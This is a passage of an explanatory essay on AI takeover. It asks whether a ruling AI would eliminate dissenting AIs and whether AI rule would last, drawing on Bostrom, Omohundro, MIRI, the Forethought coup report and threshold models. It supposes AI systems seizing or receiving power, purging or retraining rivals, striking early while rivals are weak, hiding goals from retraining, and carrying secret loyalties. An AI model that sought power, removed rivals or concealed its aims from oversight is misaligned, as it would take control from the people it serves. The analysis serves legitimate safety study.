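# Would AI rulers eliminate dissenting AIs, and would an AI-run society be stable?

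## What does the argument claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly act on their own, and people who study AI safety, the field concerned with how such systems could do serious harm, have asked for decades whether AIs might come to hold power over humans. Most of that work is about the contest between humans and machines. A smaller body of argument is about what would happen among the machines afterwards, once there is a ruling AI, meaning an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that can enforce its decisions on humans and on other AIs. A dissenting AI is one that opposes the ruling AI's aims or refuses its orders, openly or in secret. The two main questions are whether a dissenting AI would survive and whether the social order set up by the ruling AI would last.

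One pessimistic argument answers no to the first question and yes to the second. It has six steps, each with its own point of doubt:

1. AI systems gain power over humans. They might take it, or humans might hand it to them.
2. Some AI disagrees with how the ruling AI uses that power. How often this would happen depends on whether AIs with goals of their own would unite or turn on each other.
3. The disagreement threatens the ruling AI. This is a claim about motive: why would an AI in power care what a weaker one wants?
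4. The ruling AI can detect the dissenting AI and eliminate it, whether by deletion, retraining, exclusion or loss of computing power. If rival AIs can make deals that hold, they may be able to protect each other.
5. Other AIs comply with the elimination, or help. The doubts here are how a ban on dissent can hold when most subjects dislike it, and what groups of AI agents do with a dissenter when researchers put one among them.
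6. The regime therefore lasts. It might not, if the ruling group goes on to remove its own members, or if AI governments fail for reasons that have nothing to do with dissent.

The argument matters because, in a world with many AIs, at least a few might side with humans, and if the six steps hold, those few don't last long. More familiar accounts of AI risk stop earlier. AI Impacts, a research project that catalogues arguments about AI, outlines what appears to be the most discussed extinction scenario, in which AI systems with goals outperform humans at strategic decisions, use that advantage to take control of the future, and shape it in ways humans would not want. The AI systems in that outline all work toward the same ends, while the six steps describe what follows if AI systems disagree.

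Elimination and permanence can also occur separately. If every AI agrees with the ruler, step 2 fails and no AI is eliminated, but the regime may be more stable as a result. A ruler that tolerates dissent might last too, and one that purges eagerly might cause its own downfall. Elimination happens by this route only if steps 1 to 5 all hold, which can be much less likely than any single step holding. Someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it held, would give all five together about a 33 percent chance.

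### Rulers and dissenters

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. A dissenting AI is one that disagrees with its ruler, whether or not either of them is misaligned. The dissenter may be just as misaligned as the ruler. Or the ruler may be well aligned, in which case the dissenter could be the one humans should fear.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for the most complete form of rule, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability), a world dictatorship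 or a democratic world republic. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

Step 4 is true of a singleton by definition, since an agency that couldn't stop a threatening dissenter wouldn't qualify. Step 3 doesn't follow from the definition. Bostrom allowed for singletons that contain a great variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as liberal democracies do, and even for a machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise stays almost invisible. A singleton could have the power to remove any dissenter but want to remove few or none, so predicting a purge also requires an argument about its motives.

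The alternative is a world with several powerful AIs, none of which can overrule the rest. One of them might still rule a country, or a company's data centres, but a dissenting AI would have somewhere else to go. Bostrom listed the checks on a bad state in a world of many states: competitors overtake it, other states invade or intervene, some of its people emigrate, and more successful societies give it a model for reform. A bad singleton faces none of these checks. Most of them have an obvious counterpart among AIs, since a rival could run a copy of the dissenter on its own machines or step in to protect it. Bostrom expected better surveillance and reliable lie detection to help a singleton form, and wide use of cryptography to hinder one that relies on strong central control.

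A ruler would also have different reasons to fear different dissenters. Some would have different final goals, meaning they want something else for its own sake. Suppose the ruling AI wants to turn the planets into computers and another AI wants to leave them as they are. The second AI could obey every order for years while it waited for an opening, so the ruler would need a way to discover its goals other than watching its behavior.

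An AI might also refuse a particular order even if it shares all of the ruler's goals. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might decline to cut off a city. The ruler would easily detect this, because the city would still have power, but it would worry about the precedent and about not fully controlling the grid.

Another kind of dissent is sympathy for humans, where an AI gives weight to their welfare, or to their say in what happens, when the ruling AI does not. Such an AI would probably also end up refusing orders. People who hope for an AI ally have this kind of dissenter in mind, but it may be the rarest kind. Two misaligned AIs can oppose each other without either caring about humans, so evidence that AIs would fight among themselves is not by itself evidence that any of them would side with humans.

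### Obedience without agreement

Step 5 requires other AIs to go along with an elimination, perhaps including some that privately agree with the victim. An ordinary office illustrates how that could happen.

Ten people work for a manager who gives a bad mark to anyone who leaves at five o'clock. All ten would like to leave then, and if six or more left together, nothing would happen to them, because the manager can't punish most of the team at once. But anyone who leaves alone gets the bad mark, so it makes sense to stay until seven if the other nine stay, and to leave at five if they leave. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both what game theorists call an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The team has a coordination problem, because each person's best choice depends on what the others do, and the group can get stuck for years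 in an equilibrium that all of them dislike.

Suppose each of the ten now learns privately that the other nine also want to go home. That may change nothing. Ann knows Ben wants to leave, but she doesn't know that he knows she does too, so she can't count on him to leave at five. If someone instead reads out the results of an anonymous poll at a team meeting, everyone hears them, everyone knows that everyone heard them, and so on without end. The team's discontent is then common knowledge. Staying until seven is still an equilibrium, so they may all stay, but each of them now has a much better reason to expect others to leave at five.

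A ruling AI in the manager's position would gain from keeping complaints private even if it could do nothing about the discontent itself. Bostrom described a version with no manager, in which a moral code spreads whose followers are supposed to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor one another well enough, the remaining agents may join out of self-interest, and the code can become universal. Bostrom counted a sufficiently detailed code of this kind as a singleton, so the "ruler" in the six steps could be a moral code.

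### What would count as stable

A "stable" regime could mean one in which nobody carries out a coup and the same ruler stays in charge, one whose values don't change, so that whoever is in charge pursues the same ends, or merely one whose overall order doesn't collapse. A regime can be stable in one of these senses but not in another. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out in 1964, but the Soviet Union remained a one-party state without him and didn't break up until 1991.

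A ruling AI might also hold power without interruption while its aims changed slightly with each new version. Humans under a hostile ruler might welcome or dread that drift, depending on its direction. Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Preventing such challenges would protect the ruler more against coups than against changes in its own aims.

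### Power taken and power given

At the end of the 1990s, writers such as Kevin Warwick predicted that machines would dominate humans because they would be more intelligent. Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, replied that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies, and that these writers had mostly assumed machines would want to dominate. He also questioned why a machine would make the great effort that power over humans would require. Perri 6, another critic of the takeover predictions, doubted that purely rational machines could act collectively unless they first became something like full members of human society. Whitby (2000), in *The possibility of robot domination*, found this argument powerful but not strong enough to rule out a takeover.

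These objections are strongest for scenarios in which AI systems seize control, either against human resistance or before humans notice. They are much weaker if humans hand over power. An AI that people have put in charge needs no urge to dominate, and it doesn't have to turn its intelligence into power, because its owners have already given it power.

Humans could lose power to AI without anyone deciding that they should. Dean Ball is head of strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, which published his essay *The Silent Consensus* as his personal view. In it, he imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than people can. Human involvement slows this firm down, so its managers and owners have a strong incentive to hand over control. If the same thing happened across the economy, humans would lose their primacy in commerce and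 perhaps, later, their political power. Some researchers call this kind of process "gradual disempowerment", a term that CBS News traced to a paper from early 2025 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Ball opposes the outcome. He told a Harvard audience that people in the industry accept it because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

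In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether humans should hand control to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Earlier in the month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a cure for cancer in exchange for all human control "a terrible sales pitch", according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* in The Straits Times. On 25 November *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, connected the criticism to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Supporters of the idea compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics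 show the machine is safer, insisting on a human driver causes avoidable deaths. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is hard to tell how many employees hold this view.

Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told The New York Times in February that people would want AI to take over decisions that affect lives and safety. Amodei answered the same day that he wanted no surrender of human free will and that it was "absurd" to suggest otherwise. He argued that even if autocrats or AI governments made faster or better decisions, people should not give up self-determination to get them. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), explained that Amodei's reply distinguishes between governing, which he opposes giving to AI, and particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a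 cancer drug, which he has mixed views on letting AI complete by itself. Axios stood by its reporting. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that the executives may be closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests, and Altman and Amodei have both called a handover a terrible idea.

None of these three executives publicly defends government by AI, but they leave open whether delegation can continue task by task without amounting to the same thing. Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude made over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Writing code is far from ruling, but Ball's account consists of steps like this. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements but argued that no AI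 company has a workable plan for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent systems. On that view, the only better alternative is not to build them.

How an AI came to power would affect the later steps. An AI that seized power would probably be surrounded by AIs that developers had trained to serve humans, and some of those might resist. An AI that was given power would inherit legal authority and the tools companies already use to monitor, retrain and shut down their models. Some people who reject AI rule also defend these tools. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose proposal thezvi discusses, wants humans to stay in control by helping aligned AIs stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Humans would give the orders under that plan, but a ruling AI would need the same ability to find and stop disobedient AIs.

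## Why would an AI in power remove AIs that disagree with it?

A ruling AI that can find and stop disobedient AIs may still have no reason to do so. The third of the six steps is the claim that disagreement threatens the ruler. The usual defence of this claim starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to make paperclips both need computers, and both need to stay switched on.

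Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives" and argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have them unless designers explicitly counteracted them. His example in a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would try to stop anyone from turning it off, because once off it could play no more games. It would also gather resources and guard its goals against change, because a later version with different goals might give up chess.

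That talk was mostly about one machine at a time, but its reasoning can also be applied to a ruler and its rivals. A dissenting AI strong enough to replace the ruler could undo all of the ruler's plans at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar argument in *The Problem*. MIRI wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, and its best-known writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. MIRI argues that humans could threaten a superintelligence, at least by building a second one with different goals, and that a superintelligence with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals would probably use it. By this reasoning, a capable rival AI is a bigger threat than any human, since much of the danger from humans is that they might build one.

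The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* also mentions that an AI might kill humans early to stop them from creating other AIs. One reply to the post guessed that killing humans would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, not counting what it would lose by slowing down to keep the Earth habitable. If that guess is right, preventing rivals is a much better reason to kill humans than gaining resources.

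### Does a useful thing become a goal?

Critics accept that power would help an agent reach its goals but deny that the agent will therefore pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses the example of a bank robbery to separate these two claims, which are often confused. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but many of them wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related objection from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, that random desires would bias an agent towards certain choices without guaranteeing any of them. An AI trained to dislike destroying other AIs might leave its rivals alone, even at some risk to itself.

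Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of the idea holds when stated precisely. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position.

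But this kind of ranking leaves many pairs of positions unordered. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely, at about 11 percent each. Position B lets it raise any one outcome to a 25 percent chance and leaves the other nine at about 8 percent each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest prefers A, because B leaves an 8 percent chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that values only one outcome prefers B, because B makes that outcome more likely. Nobody can predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

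Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome is valuable whichever outcome an agent wants, so such power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying to get it. In a world of many powers, where none can hope for that much, he thinks the argument may be of relatively little use for predicting what AIs will do.

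A singleton already has near-absolute power, and almost any goal would give it a strong reason to keep that power. It therefore has an instrumental reason to remove AIs that could overthrow it or help others do so, but this reason doesn't apply to AIs that merely disagree with it. Few dissenters could take its power away. For example, an AI that runs a warehouse and objects to the ruler's treatment of humans doesn't endanger the ruler.

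Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from someone else. He imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each member has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and won't defer, he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous. Dissenting AIs disagree with the ruler about what should happen, but some of them may be willing to defer. An AI that argues against an order and then carries it out is much less of a threat than one that agrees in public while waiting for a chance to resist.

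### Retrain, restrict or delete

A ruling AI that controls the computers has more ways to deal with a dissenter than a human ruler, who can jail, exile or kill one. It can retrain a dissenting AI until it no longer disagrees, restrict it to work where its disagreement does no harm, or leave the existing copy running and never make another. Permanently deleting a dissenting AI requires deleting every copy and backup, as the pseudonymous blogger A. Nobody notes in a forum post about war between AIs.

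The ruler's choice depends on the risk of revolt, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the ruler would lose 100 units of value in a successful revolt, and the dissenter's work is worth 3. Deleting the dissenter loses that work and uses up 1 more unit, for a total loss of 4. Retraining uses up 1 unit and keeps the work, but leaves a 1 percent chance of a successful revolt. That adds an expected loss of 1, for a total of 2. Tolerating the dissenter keeps the work and uses up nothing, so the expected loss depends only on how likely a successful revolt is.

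| | Risk of revolt is 1% | Risk of revolt is 20% | Risk is 20%, and retraining leaves 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Retrain | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Delete | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If retraining is reliable, the ruler should tolerate any dissenter whose risk of revolt is below 2 percent and retrain the rest. Deleting a dangerous dissenter is the best choice only if retraining would leave its risk of revolt above 3 percent.

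Retraining a dissenting AI counts as eliminating it, because the AI can no longer act on its disagreement. A ruling AI might eliminate more dissenters than a human ruler would, but destroy fewer of them, because it could remove the disagreement by retraining a useful worker instead of destroying it.

There are theoretical reasons to doubt that retraining a dissenting AI would be reliable. Omohundro argued that an AI would protect its goals, and that a truly intelligent one would treat any barrier to what it wants as a problem to solve. MIRI thinks today's training methods change surface behaviour without deeply instilling the goals developers want. If so, a retrained dissenter might only have learned to hide its views. But MIRI is worried about humans training systems smarter than themselves. A ruling AI would often be retraining weaker systems, perhaps with much better methods, so it would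 be more likely to succeed.

Restricting a dissenter by isolating it has a different drawback, since the ruler loses most of the dissenter's work. MIRI makes a similar point about developers, who could make a superintelligence harmless by burying it underground with no network connection or human contact, but it would then be useless to them. The ruler could, however, keep one isolated copy and consult it now and then.

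Each dissenter is also a separate case in the table, but a ruler might delete a harmless one to frighten the others. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an exception to the rule that AIs protect their goals from change. In a conflict, an AI might deliberately give itself a desire for retribution, even retribution that sets back its other goals, and then show its opponents that it had done so. The threat would be credible because the AI would now want to carry it out. A ruler that had changed itself this way would punish dissenters even where tolerance is the better choice in the table.

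### Acting before a rival grows

Risk also changes over time. Suppose the dissenter's risk of revolt is 1 percent this year but will be 20 percent next year, when it will have hidden copies that the ruler can't reach. This year's risk alone wouldn't justify retraining it. But waiting has an expected loss of about 21, compared with 2 for retraining now, so the ruler should act while the dissenter is still weak. A. Nobody takes this reasoning to an extreme and suggests that the first sign of conflict between superintelligent AIs would be the sudden, unexplained failure of other highly advanced systems. This is speculative, but a ruler that intends to strike has good reason to do so early and quietly.

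But the ruler has to guess which AIs will grow. If only one in fifty dissenters of this kind would ever become that dangerous, the average loss from waiting is about 1.4, and tolerance again has the smallest loss. The ruler can often prevent the growth as well. An AI that runs on the ruler's own machines gets only as much computing power as the ruler allows, so dealing with it is less urgent than dealing with an AI in another country or company that can expand freely. When two such AIs can each attack the other, fear that the other will strike first may be enough to start a fight, but that is a separate problem from how a ruler treats its subjects.

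### The price of loyalty

So far, we have counted only the value of the dissenter's work, but its disagreement may also be valuable because a critic can notice mistakes that the ruler has missed. Suppose the criticism is worth another 20 to the ruler, and retraining or deleting the dissenter would end it. At a 20 percent risk of revolt, the ruler still loses 20 by tolerating the dissenter, but now loses 22 by retraining it and 24 by deleting it. Tolerance is therefore the ruler's best option, despite the risk.

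Human dictators have trouble getting honest criticism. The economist Ronald Wintrobe explained in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) that people who fear punishment pretend to be loyal, so the more a dictator represses, the less he knows about who really supports him. He also hears less about policies that are failing.

Dictators may even prefer bad advisers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a vizier, the ruler's chief minister, has to decide whether to side with a plotter. A competent vizier can tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he can switch sides when the plot is likely to succeed. An incompetent vizier can't tell, so he is safer staying loyal. Weak or vulnerable rulers therefore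 choose mediocre ministers and put up with the poor results. One of the two researchers called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is a poor basis for precise forecasts. Gehlbach and two co-authors are extending it to relationships in which the agent can stage a coup and become the ruler.

A ruling AI could face the same trade-off, because an AI that forecasts well enough to be useful to the ruler can probably also forecast whether a revolt would succeed.

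Dictators have to infer loyalty from behaviour, but a ruling AI might be able to read its subordinates' internal states, because their computations run on hardware that the ruler may own. If it could tell honest critics from plotters, it could keep the critics and remove the plotters. It could also learn what a subordinate expects to happen, even if the subordinate is too frightened to report it honestly.

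MIRI is sceptical that this kind of reading would work. It argues that the same machinery that makes a superintelligence work would also make it dangerous, so there is no separate "badness" circuit to monitor. It also warns that if developers reject AIs whose thoughts look dangerous, training may drive such thoughts "underground", where the developers can no longer see them. But the interpretability researchers it quotes on how little anyone understands about neural networks were writing in June 2024, and a superintelligence might be able to use interpretability tools effectively even if humans can't.

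Even if an AI ruler could read its subordinates' minds perfectly, that would solve only part of its problem. The ruler would learn what a subordinate wants today, but a competent subordinate with no disloyal thoughts may still change sides next year when a strong plotter makes an offer. The ruler would therefore have to keep reading, and quickly enough to act on what it found. Mind-reading can also only recover criticism that a subordinate is hiding. If the ruler has trained its subordinates until they agree with it about everything, they have no hidden criticism to find, and they will miss the same mistakes that it does.

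### Human rulers with AI staff

The ruler might also be a person who governs through AIs. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to obey. The report calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power" throughout history. One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior officials at the US Justice Department resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. It also notes that soldiers have often refused to take part in coups.

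AI systems that are loyal to one person would remove this check. They could replace soldiers and civil servants before a coup, and strikers after it. Once in power, the leader could replace even the allies who had helped, and might stay in power indefinitely. The report's argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategic planning, and the report makes no claim about how many leaders would want to attempt this.

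They don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and they think there will be pressure to make them follow the law. They worry more about how the details will be settled. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies clearly which comes first. In another, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on a system that will replace senior staff. Management rejects the limits, arguing that they would hurt productivity, so the system follows any legal instruction, including unethical ones that could later help a coup.

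Davidson and colleagues want the documents that describe how a model should behave to require AI systems to follow the law, and to require those that do AI research to refuse to give other systems secret loyalties. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, similarly asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. To someone planning a coup, a model that obeyed this rule would be an AI that its developer had built to dissent.

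Refusal built into an AI has weaknesses that human refusal doesn't. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems will by default know much less than humans about their situation and be easier to fool, since someone can give them false reports of recent events or train them on false claims. They might not recognise a coup. In a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what the law is, an instruction to follow the law gives an AI little guidance. A leader who controls an AI's training can also remove its tendency to refuse. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues also recommend outside audits of models, military AI from more than one supplier, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

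### Choosing what to build

A ruler who controls training may never need to remove dissenting AIs, because it can avoid building them, as management does in the scenario at the AI company. Davidson and colleagues describe how the same result could spread. A chief executive has one generation of AI systems made secretly loyal, those systems build the next generation to be loyal too, and eventually loyal systems reach the government and the military. Davidson and colleagues think the first insertion of secret loyalty is the hardest, partly because other models might detect and oppose it. Once loyal systems work throughout the development process, they would help with later insertions. Dissenting AIs could therefore do the most good early on, before the future ruler is recognizable as one.

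A ruling AI could do the same with its own successors and subordinates, provided it can build AIs that reliably want what it wants. MIRI argues that human developers can't do this with current methods, and that training tends to produce unpredictable substitutes for the intended goal. If the ruling AI has the same problem, some of the AIs it builds will disagree with it by accident, and deleting and replacing a dissenter may not produce a more loyal AI. If it has solved this problem, it can prevent disagreement from the start and would not need a purge. Humans would be no better off in that case, because the AI that might have helped them would never have been built.

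## How can a ban on dissent hold when nearly everyone dislikes it?

A ruling AI that can't build subordinates with exactly its own aims will have to govern some that dislike its orders. There may be millions of them, too many to punish if they all refused at once. But they may be too afraid of each other to refuse together, so the ruler may not have to punish them itself.

### The two-rule society

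The blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes an imaginary country with two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. If anyone breaks a rule, speaks out against one or fails to enforce one, everyone else must unite to kill them. Everybody hates this system, including the leaders. But as long as citizens expect one another to follow the rules, they take the shocks and would help kill a neighbour who didn't. Alexander got the idea from a passing remark by Bostrom about a dystopia that has no dictator and survives even though every citizen hates it.

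Suppose an agent loses d by obeying, k by helping to punish someone, and K by being punished. If everyone else follows the rules, an agent that refuses to obey avoids losing d but loses K, and one that refuses to punish a rule-breaker avoids losing k but also loses K. So if d and k are both below K, no agent gains by deviating alone. (If a single punishment covers both offences, d + k must also be less than K, or an agent would gain by breaking both rules.) For example, if d is 20, k is 5 and K is 100, an agent that stops taking the shocks ends up 80 worse off, and one that refuses to punish its neighbour ends up 95 worse off. These conditions can hold even if nobody wants the rule or benefits from it.

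The duty to kill has to include killing people who shirk it. If citizens could safely refuse to kill, each would avoid k by leaving the job to others. Soon no one would kill, and no one would have a reason to take the shocks. The ban on criticism, meanwhile, stops the citizens' hatred of the system from becoming common knowledge, which is what happened to the discontent in the office once someone read out the poll.

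Some groups are stuck in a bad situation for a different reason. In another of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. A farm that takes out its filter saves $299 whatever the other farms do, so every farm has a reason to cheat even if they all agreed to use filters. An agreement to end the shocks would need no policing, since nobody would want to go back to them. The citizens only need a good reason to believe that the others will stop at the same moment.

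A ruling AI could forbid its subordinates to object to its treatment of humans, and order them to cut off the computing power of any AI that objects or refuses to help punish objectors. Every subordinate might privately object and still comply. Even the ruler could have trouble ending the ban, because if it invited objections, its subordinates might think it was testing their loyalty.

K depends on what an AI could still achieve if the regime left it alone. An AI that wants to prove theorems can keep doing so under almost any ruler, so it has a lot to lose. But an AI that cares only about human welfare, and expects the ruler to ruin it whatever happens, loses very little by being deleted, so it might speak out even with little hope of success. The threat of deletion is therefore weakest against some of the AIs that humans would most like as allies, though the regime can still delete the ones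 it fails to deter.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

The arithmetic above depends on everyone else carrying out the punishments. Researchers who study human cooperation have trouble explaining why anyone would punish, even to enforce a good rule. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing cheats is a public good. Someone who cooperates but never punishes gets the benefit without the burden of punishing, so punishers should tend to do worse.

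An obvious remedy is to punish those who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tried this in 1986 with computer simulations. Twenty agents got repeated chances to cheat. When an agent cheated, it gained 3 points and each of the others lost 1. Each agent had a level of boldness, which was how much risk of being seen it would accept, and a level of vengefulness, which was its chance of punishing a cheater it saw. When an agent punished a cheater, the punisher lost 2 points and the cheater lost 9. After every four rounds, the highest scorers left two copies of themselves and the lowest scorers left none, with occasional random changes to the copies.

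Axelrod concluded that the norm against cheating would collapse in this simulation, because vengeful agents lost points by punishing cheats while all the others benefited without punishing anyone. He then let agents also punish anyone who saw cheating and did nothing. As before, the punisher lost 2 points and the agent punished lost 9. The norm became established in all five of his runs, each 100 generations long.

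Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt this simulation and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, with computing power Axelrod didn't have. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as he had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The norm collapsed because it had worked so well. Once the agents had become very timid, they cheated only when they were unlikely to be seen. An agent that saw someone cheat and ignored it was just as unlikely to be caught. Forgiving agents therefore did slightly better than vengeful ones and gradually replaced them, until too few agents punished cheating to deter it. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from cheating from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because agents cheated often enough that ignoring it stayed risky.

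Axelrod's result also depended on extreme punishments. In a single round, an agent could gain 3 points by cheating but lose as many as 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for failing to punish, and the points lost by those who imposed it, to a tenth of their original values, the norm quickly collapsed. They considered this version more realistic. People may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom grumble at colleagues who don't complain about it.

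These agents didn't reason or look ahead, so the simulations are only weak evidence of what intelligent subjects would do. They do suggest that a regime could lose its enforcers if they have no dissent to punish. If no AI has objected to anything for years, an AI that would no longer punish an objector looks the same as one that would. A ruling AI could deal with this by staging objections and punishing whoever ignored them, or by copying its enforcers exactly so that they never drift. Preventing this loss would be harder in a society held together only by a shared code, with no ruler to run such tests.

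Axelrod's agents enforced a useful norm, but the same logic applies to other norms. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed in a mathematical model that if punishment hurts enough, a population can be stable when its members follow a rule, punish those who break it and punish those who fail to punish. The rule can be almost anything, including one that harms the whole group.

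Enforcement has a better chance of lasting in a later model. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), Boyd, Gintis and colleagues noted that punishers are at a disadvantage only when there is somebody to punish, so their disadvantage shrinks as cheating becomes rare. In a society where everyone obeys, being willing to kill is no disadvantage, but an enforcer can also safely stop being willing.

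### Ten voices or one

Drift of this kind is slow, but a ban on dissent can also fail very quickly if enough subjects break it together. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) modelled people who dislike their government but hide it while the opposition looks weak. Kuran called this hiding preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards and penalties for taking a side in public against the discomfort of lying about what they think. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer, so each person has a threshold level of open opposition at which they would change sides.

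Thresholds can come from the penalties and losses in the two-rule society. Suppose the expected penalty for refusing to obey is K times the share of agents who still enforce the rules, and ignore k. If K is 100, an agent that loses 20 by obeying will refuse only when more than 80 percent of the others have stopped enforcing. An agent that loses 90 by obeying will refuse once more than 10 percent have stopped.

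In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) used a crowd of 100 potential rioters to illustrate how much can depend on one person. The same point can be illustrated with ten AIs. Suppose the first will speak out even if no other has, the second will speak once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for all nine others. The first AI speaks, so the second does too. The third then joins them, and eventually all ten are speaking.

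If the AI with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first AI would still speak, but no others would join it, because each would be waiting for at least two to speak.

| Thresholds of the ten AIs | Average threshold | How many speak out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1 for every AI | 1 | 0 |

The last row adapts an example from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Its ten AIs are, on average, by far the most willing to protest, but none will go first. An observer who saw only silence, or only one dissenter, could easily conclude that the others were content.

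A ruler that knew the thresholds could stop the protest in the first row by removing a single AI. If it removed the AI whose threshold is 0, nobody would speak. Removing the AI whose threshold is 1 would leave only one speaker, even though the removed AI would never have started the protest. If it removed the AI whose threshold is 5, the protest would stop at five AIs. The number of AIs that a ruler eliminates may therefore be a poor guide to how much dissent it has prevented.

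It also means that a ruler who assesses each dissenter separately can miscalculate. An AI that couldn't hurt the ruler by itself may be dangerous because others would follow it. Kuran thought this explained why revolutionary governments repress so early, and why their targets include people who risked their lives for the revolution. The new leaders remember how quickly support for the old government vanished, and fear that any opposition they tolerate could grow just as fast.

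Human rulers don't know the thresholds, and neither does anyone else. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure. He fled 16 months later. Kuran reports that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. In one of Kuran's numerical examples, a fifth of the population fully supports the opposition in private, but nobody says so in public. If people came to expect more than 15 percent to speak out, everyone eventually would.

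Kuran later applied the idea to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, in *Now out of Never*. By hiding what they thought, people had given governments they despised an "aura of invincibility" and misled themselves about the chances of an uprising. A ban on dissent can therefore look strongest shortly before it fails. But under the same model, if no shock sets off an uprising, a hated government may last as long as its subjects keep quiet.

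### What differs when the subjects are AIs

Copies of one AI start with the same threshold for speaking out. If each copy responds only to what it sees the others do, a threshold of 0 makes them all speak immediately, and any higher threshold keeps them all silent because none will go first. This favours a ruler whose subjects are all copies of one cautious model.

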